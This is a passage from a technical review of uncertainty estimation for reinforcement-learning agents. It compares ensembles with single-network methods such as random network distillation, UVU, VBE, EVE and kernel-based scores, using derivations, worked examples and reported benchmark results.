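The rank-one agent loses its lead over EDAC when EDAC has its original number of networks. It matches full ensembles on these tasks despite its small size.

Nguyen and colleagues' agent took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps and used 0.97 GB of memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for PBRL, and 32.4 seconds and 1.4 GB for CQL. Not all of the speed comes from the architecture, because the agent updates its policy only every second step and, unlike PBRL and CQL, does not sample extra actions outside the dataset. The agent took 55% as long as CQL. An and colleagues, using a different GPU, found that SAC with two separate networks took 56% as long as CQL, and EDAC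 took 81%. Nguyen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of sharing weights, which would have required also training separate networks with their own losses.

These results do not contradict the failures on the mazes. BatchEnsemble, which has the same layer, also did well on the three robots, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test their agent on any mazes. Their agent also uses the shared minimum as its target, and that target failed on the mazes even with separate networks.

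The rank-one agent was also very sensitive to the number of members. On one walking dataset, it scored 92.9 with five members and 112.8 with ten, but 23 with 15 and 0.4 with 20. Its average predicted value fell from 373 with ten members to −5 million with 15. By the formula for the minimum, going from ten to 15 members increases the penalty only from 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. That would have little effect if the spread stayed the same, so the spread probably grew out of control during training.

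### When a few members are enough

MSG performed about as well with four separate networks as with 64 on the robot datasets, which resemble demonstrations of the task. On the smallest maze for the four-legged robot, four networks scored 98.6 and 64 scored 97.8. The difference was much larger in tasks that required combining parts of many recorded routes. In the largest of a second set of mazes, 64 networks scored 159 and four scored 59, though the standard deviations across seeds were 49 and 59.

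Small ensembles were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, and the time per step does not include the compute used for tuning. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran MSG with eight hyperparameter settings and five seeds on each of the main maze datasets, or 40 training runs per dataset for each ensemble size. If a smaller ensemble needs a finer search, it can use more compute overall than a larger one.

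Good calibration is weak evidence that a small ensemble is enough. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are, on average, as large as it predicts. A small ensemble's variance estimates are noisy, but averaging can hide this because overestimates offset underestimates. An offline policy that avoids uncertainty favors actions whose variances are too low by chance, so the errors don't cancel out over the actions it chooses.

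A value function's errors are also harder to measure from recorded data than those of a model that imitates a robot's operator. The imitation model's predictions can be compared directly with the recorded actions. A value function predicts the long-run reward of the agent's own policy, including for actions that nobody recorded. An offline dataset has no correct values for those actions, yet these are where the agent most needs a reliable variance estimate.

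## Can a single network reproduce the variance of an ensemble?

Methods that share weights among ensemble members still produce several value functions and compute the variance of their predictions. Other methods replace the value ensemble with one network, trained so that its error or output gives the variance an ensemble would have had. The simplest of these is random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019 to guide exploration.

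### Copying a random network

RND uses two networks with the same architecture. The first, $g$, keeps its random starting weights. The second, $u$, learns to match the output of $g$ on the dataset's inputs by minimizing squared error. The uncertainty estimate at an input $x$ is $\tfrac12(u(x)-g(x))^2$. It is small at inputs like those in the dataset, where $u$ has learned to match $g$, and can be large elsewhere.

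In the linear model with one training example, $(1,0)$, suppose both networks compute $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training makes the first weight of $u$ equal to that of $g$ but doesn't change the second. At $(0.6,0.8)$, the two outputs therefore differ by 0.8 times the difference between their second weights. If all starting weights are independent with variance $\alpha^2$, the difference between the second weights has variance $2\alpha^2$, and half the squared error averages $0.64\alpha^2$. An ensemble of such models has the same variance at this input, although $u$ was not trained on the ensemble's target.

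### Why the copying error equals an ensemble's variance

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove the same equality for infinitely wide networks. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step at $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the infinite-width limit it does neither, so training has an exact solution. For training inputs $X$, targets $Y$ and a starting function $f_0$, the trained network is

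$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + c(x)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big), \qquad c(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The targets add the same amount, $c(x)Y$, to every member of an ensemble. The members therefore differ only in the remainder $f_0(x)-c(x)f_0(X)$. In RND the targets are $g(X)$, and the error after training is

$$u_\infty(x)-g(x) = (u_0-g)(x) - c(x)\,(u_0-g)(X).$$

This is the ensemble's remainder with $u_0-g$ in place of $f_0$. The difference between two independent random functions has twice the variance of one of them, so

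$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(u_\infty(x)-g(x)\big)^2\Big] = \operatorname{var}\big(f_\infty(x)\big).$$

The paper's own statement of this corollary omits the factor ½, but its proof includes it.

The theorem requires that $u$, $g$ and the ensemble members have the same fully connected architecture and independent, normally distributed starting weights, with each layer scaled according to its width. Training must minimize squared error in infinitely small steps until it converges. In a network of finite width, the hidden layers learn features during training, which changes the kernel and makes the equality only approximate. Zanger and colleagues compared the two quantities in two-layer networks, using ten training inputs, 5,000 test inputs and 512 separately trained networks. The discrepancy fell sharply as the layers became wider. The inputs had only three dimensions, so the experiment confirms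 the algebra but is little evidence about large networks trained on images.

The equality holds on average over random starting weights. A single pair of networks gives a noisy estimate of the variance, because its error at $x$ is one draw from a normal distribution. The square of that error estimates the variance with a relative standard error of 141%, and about a quarter of the time it is less than a tenth of the true value.

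Practical versions of RND therefore give $u$ and $g$ several output heads and average the squared errors over them. In the infinite-width limit, the heads are independent even though they share all their hidden layers. The average over $K$ heads then has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks. Its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 14% for 100 heads and 6% for 512.

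Each extra head adds only a set of output weights, so this precision takes little extra computation. But the heads are independent only because the hidden layers do not learn features in this limit. In a finite network, the shared layers can correlate the heads' errors, which makes the average less precise than it would be with the same number of independent heads.

### A random target that gives posterior samples

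An ordinary ensemble's variance is generally not a Bayesian posterior variance, even in the infinite-width limit. The covariance of the members' initial functions, $\kappa(x,x')$, determines how much they differ before training, while $\Theta$ determines how training at one input changes the prediction at another. Bayesian updating would use the same covariance for both.

For example, suppose there is one training input and one test input. Let $\kappa$ be 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and let $\Theta$ be 2 at each input and 0.6 between them. Then $c=0.3$, and the ensemble's variance at the test input is $1-2\times0.3\times0.5+0.09=0.79$. Exact Bayesian updating leaves a variance of 0.75 if the prior covariance is $\kappa$, and 1.82 if it is $\Theta$.

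Zanger and colleagues change the random target in RND so that the starting error has covariance $\Theta$. The kernel $\Theta$ is a sum of two parts, one from the last layer's weights and one from all earlier weights. The last-layer part equals $\kappa$, which is already the covariance of $u_0$, so the target has to supply the other part. They use

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\theta u_0(x)^\top \psi^*,$$

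where $\psi^*$ is a vector of random weights with zeros for the last layer. After training, the covariance of the errors $u_\infty-\tilde g$ at two inputs is

$$\Theta(x,x') - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x').$$

This is the exact posterior covariance for noise-free data under a Gaussian-process prior with covariance $\Theta$. The signed error is a posterior sample centered on zero, so it needs no factor of ½. An agent can add it to a separately trained estimate of the mean to get one plausible function. A network with $K$ heads gives $K$ such functions, and each preserves the dependence between inputs that exploration by sampling requires.

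The prior still comes from the network's architecture, not from knowledge about the task. The numerical check also covered this variant, but Zanger and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning.

### Ensemble variance as a regression problem

A trained network can also predict the variance directly. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, start from the variance that the last formula gives at a single input $q$:

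$$\operatorname{var}(q) = \Theta(q,q) - \Theta(q,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,q).$$

Calculating the second term directly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training input. But a very wide network would also predict this term at $q$ if its training targets were the similarities $\Theta(X,q)$ between the training inputs and $q$, so ordinary gradient descent can find it.

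With the Gaussian-process prior of variance 1 and one training input one length scale from $q$, the similarity between that input and $q$ is 0.61. A network with this kernel that learns to output 0.61 at the training input will predict $0.61\times0.61=0.37$ at $q$. Subtracting this from the prior variance leaves 0.63, which is the exact posterior variance.

Training a new network for every $q$ would be impractical, so contextual similarity distillation (CSD) gives one network a second input, the context $c$. The network $h(x,c)$ learns the similarity $\Theta(x,c)$ for training inputs $x$ and a variety of contexts. To estimate the variance at a new input, the agent uses that input in both places:

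$$\operatorname{var}(x) \approx \Theta(x,x)-h(x,x).$$

The network computes one vector from $x$ and another from $c$ and outputs their dot product, so it can process many pairs at once. The training targets are similarities computed from the last hidden layer of a random network, which takes less computation than using the full kernel.

Both choices make the result approximate. In the infinite-width limit, the last-layer similarities equal $\kappa$, but $\Theta$ still determines how $h$ generalizes. In the earlier example, the estimate would be $1-0.3\times0.5=0.85$, which differs from both the ordinary ensemble's variance of 0.79 and the posterior variance of 1.82.

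The context input also creates a trade-off between generalization and interference, which Zanger and colleagues acknowledge. If $h$ learned the similarity function perfectly for all inputs, $h(x,x)$ would equal $\Theta(x,x)$ everywhere and the estimated variance would be zero even where there was no data. If training on one context had no effect on the others, $h$ would solve each regression correctly but learn nothing about new contexts. No theorem shows where a trained network falls between these extremes.

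They tested CSD on classifiers, each trained on one of four sets of small images, such as handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The unfamiliar images came from the other three sets and from a distorted version of the training set. The score is the probability, in percent, that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, averaged over all combinations and ten seeds.

| Method | Detection score |
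|---|---|
| Dropout | 85.7 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0 |
| RND | 94.4 |
| CSD, training images as contexts | 96.6 |
| CSD, altered training images as contexts | 98.2 |
| CSD, unlabeled images from the test distribution as contexts | 98.6 |

CSD scored higher than the ensembles whose variance it is meant to reproduce. Part of its lead may come from sampling error in an ensemble of 15, and its departures from the ensemble's variance may also make it better at detection. The last version also had the advantage of access to the kind of images it had to detect. High detection scores are therefore not evidence that CSD reproduces an ensemble's variance accurately. The direct comparison with an ensemble is a set of plots for a two-dimensional regression problem, in which CSD's estimates resemble the variance of 100 networks.

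CSD also guided exploration in VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees through a camera. The environment gave a reward only for reaching the goal, and the agent started at one of three distances from it. The agent received CSD's estimate as an extra reward. Over ten seeds per maze, CSD was the only method that found the goal every time. RND came closest, and the ensemble with prior functions also fell short. This result supports CSD as a measure of novelty, but CSD estimates only one-step uncertainty, so the agent's value function had to propagate it to earlier states.

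### Temporal-difference training on a random reward

In the corridor, the RND and CSD estimates show no uncertainty at the first two states, because the dataset contains both state-action pairs. An agent can use these estimates as reward bonuses and learn a second value function that adds them up over time. But it learns this function only from recorded transitions, so an untried action never contributes its large bonus. The network trained on the uncertainty Bellman equation has the same limitation.

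Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) address this by changing what $u$ learns. As in RND, $g$ is a fixed random network, but it now takes a state and an action as its input. For each recorded transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$, the policy under evaluation picks the next action $a'$, and the agent computes a synthetic reward:

$$r_g = g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a').$$

The network $u$ then learns from this reward by TD learning, with the loss

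$$L = \tfrac12\Big(r_g+\gamma\,[u(s',a')]_{\text{sg}}-u(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

Half the squared difference between $u(s,a)$ and $g(s,a)$ is again the uncertainty estimate. The environment's actual rewards play no part.

By construction, $g$ is the exact value function for the synthetic reward, since $r_g+\gamma g(s',a')=g(s,a)$. If the data cover everything the policy does, $u$ can learn to match $g$ exactly. Otherwise, other functions also satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions, and training does not favor $g$ over them. Both networks can also take a description $z$ of the policy or task as input, so one pair can evaluate many policies.

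Zanger and colleagues illustrate the method on a chain with $\gamma=0.7$. The data contain only action *a*, but the policy under evaluation takes action *b* in the third state. Suppose the tables start with $g(3,b)=0.2$ and $u(3,b)=1.2$, a difference of 1. Training never changes $u(3,b)$.

Let $g(2,a)=0.5$. The synthetic reward for the transition from the second state is $0.5-0.7\times0.2=0.36$, so TD learning sets $u(2,a)=0.36+0.7\times1.2=1.2$, which is 0.7 more than $g(2,a)$. If $g(1,a)=-0.3$, the reward for the first transition is $-0.3-0.7\times0.5=-0.65$, and $u(1,a)=-0.65+0.7\times1.2=0.19$, which is 0.49 more than $g(1,a)$.

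| State and action | Squared error of UVU | Squared error of one-step RND |
|---|---|---|
| 3, *b* | 1 | 1 |
| 2, *a* | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1, *a* | 0.24 | 0 |

If the policy takes *a* in the third state instead, the data cover the whole trajectory, and UVU's errors fall to zero in all three states.

The values chosen for $g(2,a)$ and $g(1,a)$ do not affect the errors. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $g$ from the one for $u$ shows that, wherever training has converged, the error $\varepsilon=u-g$ satisfies

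$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(s',a')\big].$$

The errors keep their signs as they propagate, so errors at alternative next states can cancel. The uncertainty Bellman equation propagates variances, so it needs a negative local term to account for this cancellation.

### The equivalence for value functions

The proof for RND carries over to UVU once the solution for ordinary training is replaced by the one for TD learning. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs, $X'$ the pairs that follow them under the policy, and $r$ the rewards. In the infinite-width limit, training turns the starting function $f_0$ into

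$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\big[\Theta(X,X)-\gamma\,\Theta(X',X)\big]^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-\gamma f_0(X')-r\big).$$

The rewards shift every member of an ensemble equally, so they drop out of the variance. UVU's error follows the same formula with $u_0-g$ in place of $f_0$ and no reward. It therefore has twice the variance of the ensemble, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(u_\infty(x)-g(x)\big)^2\Big]=\operatorname{var}\big(Q_\infty(x)\big).$$

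This theorem has more conditions than the one for RND. It assumes that the dataset and the policies stay fixed, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy and often its data. It does not cover the slowly updated target networks that most deep agents use. The matrix in square brackets must also be positive definite, or TD learning may diverge.

One transition is enough to violate the last condition. Suppose the prediction is $w$ in the current state and $2w$ in the next, with no reward and $\gamma=0.9$. The target is $1.8w$, so each update moves $w$ further from zero, and the matrix is the single number $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$. An ordinary ensemble would diverge in the same way, so the problem comes from TD learning, not UVU. Zanger and colleagues normalize the networks' internal vectors to make training more stable. Giving the gradients equal length guarantees convergence in this example,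 because two states can then never be more similar to each other than a state is to itself. With many transitions, equal-length gradients make divergence less likely but do not rule it out.

As in RND, the average over $M$ heads has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ separate value functions. A single head can underestimate the uncertainty along a whole trajectory. If $u$ and $g$ happen to start only 0.1 apart at the untried action, the squared errors in the chain are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, and nothing in the first two states shows that these values are too low. Zanger and colleagues use 512 heads in their main experiment.

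### Rejecting tasks on a grid

That experiment takes place in GoToDoor, a grid world with four colored doors at random positions. The agent earns 1 point each time it opens the door of the requested color, then restarts from a random place, and this repeats until 50 steps have passed. The training data come from a policy that performs well when the requested door is on the south or west wall but follows a fixed random network when it is on the north or east wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent can reject four of six colors and must then attempt one of the remaining two.

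The data contain most combinations of grid and task, so measuring novelty at the first step is not enough to tell good tasks from bad ones. The agent has to recognize that its policy would later leave the recorded trajectories. The table gives the average return for three of the six grid sizes.

| Agent | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
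| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| RND with correction for untried actions | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

RND did worse than random rejection unless the agent also added the one-step error directly to the output of the second value function, which gives untried actions a bonus. UVU matched the ensemble of 35, and its average was slightly higher at the larger sizes. At size 10, their 90% confidence intervals overlap. If the theorem held exactly, 512 heads would be as precise as 513 networks, so lower sampling error could explain a small advantage. The scores come from the best policy found during training, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

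UVU stores far fewer weights than the large ensemble. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, one value network has about 0.8 million weights, so an ensemble of 35 has about 28 million, not counting their prior functions. UVU needs one ordinary value network plus $u$ and $g$. The three together have about 4.5 million weights, almost half of them in the output heads. Zanger and colleagues timed UVU against ensembles trained in parallel and report substantial time savings.

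Reducing the width of the networks on the largest grid lowered UVU's performance in much the same way as that of the ensemble and the plain value network. This is reassuring about finite width but does not show that the variances agree. Returns depend mainly on how the agent ranks the six tasks, so an estimate on the wrong scale would do equally well.

The implementation departs from the theory in one respect. Each head picks the next action with the highest $Q+\varepsilon_k$, so that the heads behave like separate ensemble members. But $\varepsilon_k$ has twice the ensemble's variance, so the standard deviation of $Q+\varepsilon_k$ is too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Dividing $\varepsilon_k$ by $\sqrt2$ before adding it to $Q$ would correct this.

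### The largest error as an exploration bonus

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same synthetic reward in an exploring agent called VBE. It has $k$ fixed random functions $g_i$ and $k$ predictors $u_i$, and it takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\max_i\big|u_i(s,a)-g_i(s,a)\big|.$$

They point out that this is the negative of the extra reward that a prior function adds to TD learning. VBE and UVU use it to train a separate network, so it cannot affect the estimate of the mean value.

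VBE's bonus is the maximum of several predictors' errors, so it grows with the number of predictors and does not estimate a variance. By the equivalence theorem, each error is normal with $\sqrt2$ times the ensemble's standard deviation. The median bonus is therefore about 0.95 ensemble standard deviations with one predictor and 2.6 with ten. VBE updates only one randomly chosen predictor per step, which keeps its computation at about twice that of the ordinary agent. With more predictors, each one trains less often and the bonus shrinks more slowly, so part of the bonus reflects unfinished training rather than missing data.

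Unlike a bonus added to the reward, this bonus exists before the agent has tried an action. Wahab and colleagues prove that a large enough $c$ makes the initial score of any given action exceed the highest possible value with high probability. With ten predictors, 512 normalized features and a highest value of 1, their proof requires $c$ to be about 19 for a probability of 90%, whereas their experiments on small tasks used values from 1 to 10.

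Each agent explored DeepSea without any reward, over 10,000 episodes and five runs. VBE visited every reachable state at all grid sizes, including all 1,275 on the 50-row grid. The ensemble with prior functions visited every reachable state only on the grids with 30 and 35 rows, and RND didn't do so on any grid. A version of VBE whose predictors learned to copy $g_i$ by ordinary regression visited fewer states than the full version, so TD training accounts for part of VBE's coverage.

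VBE needed only one predictor for full coverage, even though a single error is a very noisy estimate of a variance. This is probably because there were no rewards. When all other values are close to zero, even a small bonus sends the agent toward an untried action. The noise would matter more if the agent had to weigh exploration against known rewards.

With rewards, VBE learned fastest and reached the best final performance on DeepSea and three other small problems. On six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each, it did better than the ensemble with prior functions, but RND was about equal on three games and slightly better on a fourth. Wahab and colleagues saw the bonuses converge to zero in their experiments, but they have no proof that this always happens when the agent's policy changes during learning.

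### A posterior over the weights

Epistemic value estimation (EVE), the method of Schmitt and colleagues, also trains a single network, but it approximates a Bayesian posterior instead of an ensemble's variance. The network predicts the distribution of returns, $f_\theta(Z\mid s,a)$. EVE then treats the posterior over all the network's weights as a normal distribution around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$:

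$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\Big(\hat\theta,\;\tfrac1n\,\mathcal I^{-1}\Big), \qquad \mathcal I=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta)^\top\big].$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal I$ measures how strongly the data constrain each weight, and $n$ is the number of observations. The approximation relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which a posterior approaches this normal distribution as the amount of data grows. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in reinforcement learning do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

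For a network with 135,681 weights, the full matrix would have 9.2 billion distinct entries, so the agent may keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. To get a value, it draws a set of weights and runs the network. One draw is enough for an agent that explores by sampling, but estimating a variance takes many draws, even though EVE stores only a single network.

Unlike an ordinary ensemble, RND or UVU, this posterior can account for noisy rewards. In the one-state world, if one weight represents the noisy action's mean and the model is given the reward variance of 27.6, the Fisher information is $1/27.6$. The posterior variance after $n$ tries is then $27.6/n$, which is correct.

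However, the Q-learning version of EVE treats the variance of the returns as a setting. If that setting were 1 in this example, the squared gradients would average 27.6 and the estimated posterior variance would be $1/(27.6\,n)$. An action with noisier returns would then appear better known. For an untried action with its own weight, the gradients are always zero, so the formula gives an infinite variance. The algorithm adds a regularizing constant, which then determines the agent's uncertainty about that action.

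Another problem is that bootstrapping can make the variance too small. To train on individual transitions, EVE draws a return for the next state from its own model and treats it as an observation. In a table with a diagonal Fisher matrix, the variance at $(2,a)$ would shrink with every visit to that pair, even if the returns drawn for $(3,b)$ were pure guesses. Schmitt and colleagues also note that the observations overlap, which can make the agent overconfident, so they rescale $n$ by a tuned factor. They report that EVE matches Bootstrapped DQN on DeepSea.

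### The limits of a cheaper variance

Adding heads to a single network takes little extra compute and largely removes one problem of small ensembles, the sampling error in their variance estimates. When a cautious agent with five networks chose among ten equally uncertain actions, sampling error reduced its penalty from 1 to 0.46. With 512 independent heads, the penalty would be about 0.95.

The other problems remain, because the theorems show only that the estimate matches the ensemble's variance, not that this variance is correct. The estimate's size where data are missing still depends on the scale of the starting weights, and noise in the rewards still has no effect on the estimate. In the one-state world, a table trained by RND or UVU can match $g$ exactly after the agent tries the noisy action once. The estimate is then zero, although the error in the estimated mean has a variance of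 27.6. Zanger and colleagues note that the Bayesian theory of RND extends to noisy data if one adds the noise variance to the kernel matrix, but the agent would first have to know that variance at each state and action.

RND also cannot detect errors that all ensemble members share. If $u$ and $g$ are both straight lines, fitting $u$ to $g$ at two points makes them equal everywhere. RND's uncertainty estimate would therefore be zero in the earlier example, where every line fitted to $x^2$ was wrong in the same way.

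Averaging the squared errors over the heads discards the dependence between errors at different state-action pairs, but an agent that keeps the signed errors can recover it. In the chain, the error at $(2,a)$ is 0.7 times the error at $(3,b)$ in every head, so the two errors are perfectly correlated, as they would be in an ensemble.

The shape of the belief is harder to reproduce than its variance. In the infinite-width limit, every head's error is normally distributed, so even with many heads the network cannot represent a lopsided belief, such as that an untried action is probably bad but has a small chance of being very good.

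## Are there sample-free measures that do not estimate a variance?

RND and UVU each train only one pair of networks, but their output still estimates an ensemble's variance. Other sample-free measures compare a query with the whole dataset, or with all the weights of a trained network, rather than starting from a spread of predictions. They are global in that sense, but they do not necessarily cover the later steps of the policy or the dependence between values.

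### A density score for actions

The Morse network measures how closely an input resembles the training data. It combines a network $f_\phi$ with a kernel, here a function that compares two vectors and equals 1 only if they are the same. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, use it to recognize actions that an offline dataset does not support. Their network receives a state and an action and outputs a vector. The score depends on how close that vector is to the action:

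$$M_\phi(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\lVert f_\phi(s,a)-a\rVert^2\Big)$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and $1-M_\phi$ serves as the epistemic uncertainty. A network could score 1 everywhere by copying its input, so the loss also pushes down the score of random actions:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[-\log M_\phi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\text{uniform}}\,M_\phi(s,a')\Big]$$

The first term of the loss is proportional to the squared copying error on recorded actions. The second is the average score of actions drawn uniformly from all possible actions. RND relies on its network failing to copy where it has no data, whereas this loss trains the network to fail there.

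A sufficiently flexible network would minimize the loss by learning $M=\min(1,\,p/u)$, where $p(a\mid s)$ is the density of recorded actions in a state and $u$ is the density of the uniform distribution. In the one-state world with two actions, $u$ is 1/2, so if the noisy action makes up 1% of the records, its score is 0.02. The score is the same whether the agent has tried the action 10 times or 10,000 times, although the standard error of its mean falls from 1.7 to 0.05. The score therefore shows how common an action is relative to the alternatives rather than how much the agent has learned about it. Both terms of the loss also use only recorded states, so nothing in the training lowers the score in an unfamiliar state.

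Neither limitation matters much for how Zhou and colleagues use the score. Their agent extends CQL, the offline method that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. At intervals, it asks an oracle whether the recorded action or the policy's action is better in a recorded state. It prioritizes policy actions far from the recorded ones, but only if their score exceeds $\mu-n\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the dataset and $n$ is a setting. Without this filter, the oracle might prefer an action far outside the data. CQL's penalty would then raise that action's value, and no recorded transition could correct the result.

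The score also sets the strength of each action's penalty. The simplest version is $\alpha(s,a)=(1-M_\phi(s,a))\,\alpha_0$, so familiar actions receive little or no penalty. Most scores were high, which made the penalty too weak, so Zhou and colleagues replaced this linear formula with a curve that depends on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The agent performed much better than plain CQL, but it also queried a stronger policy's value function 90,000 times, so the comparison does not isolate the Morse score's contribution.

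### A distance that is also a variance

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attach a distance score to a finished robot policy called SmolVLA, which turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint and gripper readings into movements. They leave the policy unchanged. They run it once over observations from its training demonstrations, store its internal features $Z$, and compare the features $z$ of a new observation with them:

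$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, the same function of distance as in DEVOTE's prior. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities between all pairs of stored features, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 far from every demonstration and falls to $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ at an isolated demonstration. The formula contains no actions or rewards, and the method needs no second policy. Over 15 rounds of requesting new demonstrations, the lighter of the method's two versions took about 15 minutes of GPU time, compared with 15 hours for an ensemble of two policies.

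Although it looks like a pure distance, this is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, and apart from $\lambda$ it is the formula that contextual similarity distillation approximates with a different kernel. It also includes the local term that O'Donoghue and colleagues built from a network's last layer. For features $\phi$ and recorded features $\Phi$, Chowdhury and Oliveira (2020), in *Value Function Approximations via Kernel Embeddings for No-Regret Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity

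$$k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)=\lambda\,\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi,$$

in which the kernel is the dot product of the features. With one feature per state, the right-hand side is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ visits. A count, a distance to the data and a posterior variance are thus the same quantity under different kernels.

Keller and colleagues point out that, for $\lambda=0$, the square root of $u$ is also a worst-case error, which can be defined without probabilities. Every kernel has a norm that measures a function's size and roughness. If the true function has norm at most 1 and we reconstruct it as smoothly as possible from its values at the stored points, the error at $z$ is at most $\sqrt{u(z)}$. If the only stored point is one length scale from $z$, $u(z)$ is 0.63 and the error is at most 0.80.

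Unlike the Morse score, a kernel score depends on the amount of data, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly. If the score is read as a variance, $\lambda$ is the noise variance of each observation, relative to a prior variance of 1. Keller and colleagues set it to 0.001 or 0.01, so a single demonstration is enough to make an observation look almost completely familiar. That suits their purpose, since the robot should not request the same demonstration twice, and in their tests it never did. For the noisy action in the one-state world, the correct $\lambda$ would be 1 if the prior variance equaled the reward variance of 27.6, so a setting of 0.001 would make the variance after many tries a thousand times too small.

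### A potential field made of weights

The measure proposed by Singh and Principe (2021), in *A Physics inspired Functional Operator for Model Uncertainty Quantification in the RKHS*, uses the trained weights in place of the data. They place a Gaussian bump at the value of each weight $w_t$ and evaluate the average of the bumps at the network's prediction $y$:

$$\psi(y)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-w_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

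Mathematically, each bump represents a weight as a point in a function space, and the sum is the information potential field. Singh and Principe then treat $\psi$ as a wave function and solve Schrödinger's equation for the potential that would produce it:

$$H(y)=E+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\psi''(y)}{\psi(y)},$$

where the constant $E$ makes the lowest value of $H$ zero. For a single weight $w$, this works out to $H(y)=(y-w)^2/2\sigma^2$, half the squared distance from the weight in units of the kernel width. With many weights, $H$ is low where weights are dense and high where they are sparse.

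To get more detail, Singh and Principe project $\psi$ onto a series of Hermite functions, which are polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian, and compute a separate potential, called a mode, for each order. Higher modes respond to the sparse outer parts of the field. Singh and Principe argue that Bayesian methods in practice recover only central moments, such as the mean and variance. In their view, the modes describe how the density of weights changes around a prediction, and a single pass is enough to compute them.

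The modes give more detail than a variance, but they describe the weight values in one trained network, not a belief about an unknown value. Nothing in the formula represents a lopsided belief, such as a small chance that an untried action is very good. In the image tests, Singh and Principe also average the modes into one score, which discards most of the extra detail.

A more serious problem for value functions is that the input affects the score only through the prediction. If a value network correctly predicts 0.9 for a state-action pair it has visited a thousand times and also predicts 0.9 for an untried action, both predictions fall at the same point in the field and receive the same uncertainty. Moving the weights to different connections would change the network's predictions everywhere but not the field.

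Singh and Principe tested the method on two toy problems and on classifiers for three sets of small images, MNIST, K-MNIST and CIFAR-10, after rotating, shearing, shifting, zooming or brightening the test images. The task was to detect the classifier's mistakes. The method had the highest average detection score in 16 of 20 combinations of model and distortion, but its lead was 0.05 or less in all but one of these. Calibration results were mixed. On the smallest network, the method took 0.64 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.84 for dropout.

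These results may owe little to the shape of the field. The method evaluated the field at the classifier's highest output, and the size of that output is itself a common sign of confidence. A value network's output is not such a sign, because a high Q-value means that the agent expects a large reward, not that it is sure of getting one. Singh and Principe also used a very wide kernel, 80 times the width that a standard rule recommends. For the 1,022 averaged weights of the smallest network, that is roughly 20 standard deviations of the weights, which is wide enough to merge the bumps into nearly a single one.

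### Evidence as an output

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its own predictions. In the version that Charpentier and colleagues combine with DQN, an encoder first turns the state into features. For each action, a density model then estimates how common those features are, and the network multiplies this density by a constant to get an amount of evidence $n$. A separate output layer predicts the parameters $\chi$ of the return distribution. The network mixes them with fixed prior parameters:

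$$\chi_{\text{post}}=\frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}}+n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}}+n}, \qquad n_{\text{post}}=n_{\text{prior}}+n$$

Suppose the prior mean is 0 with one unit of evidence, and the network predicts a mean return of 2. If the density model gives nine units of evidence, the final mean is 1.8. If it gives none because the state is unfamiliar, the final mean is the prior mean of 0, whatever the output layer predicts.

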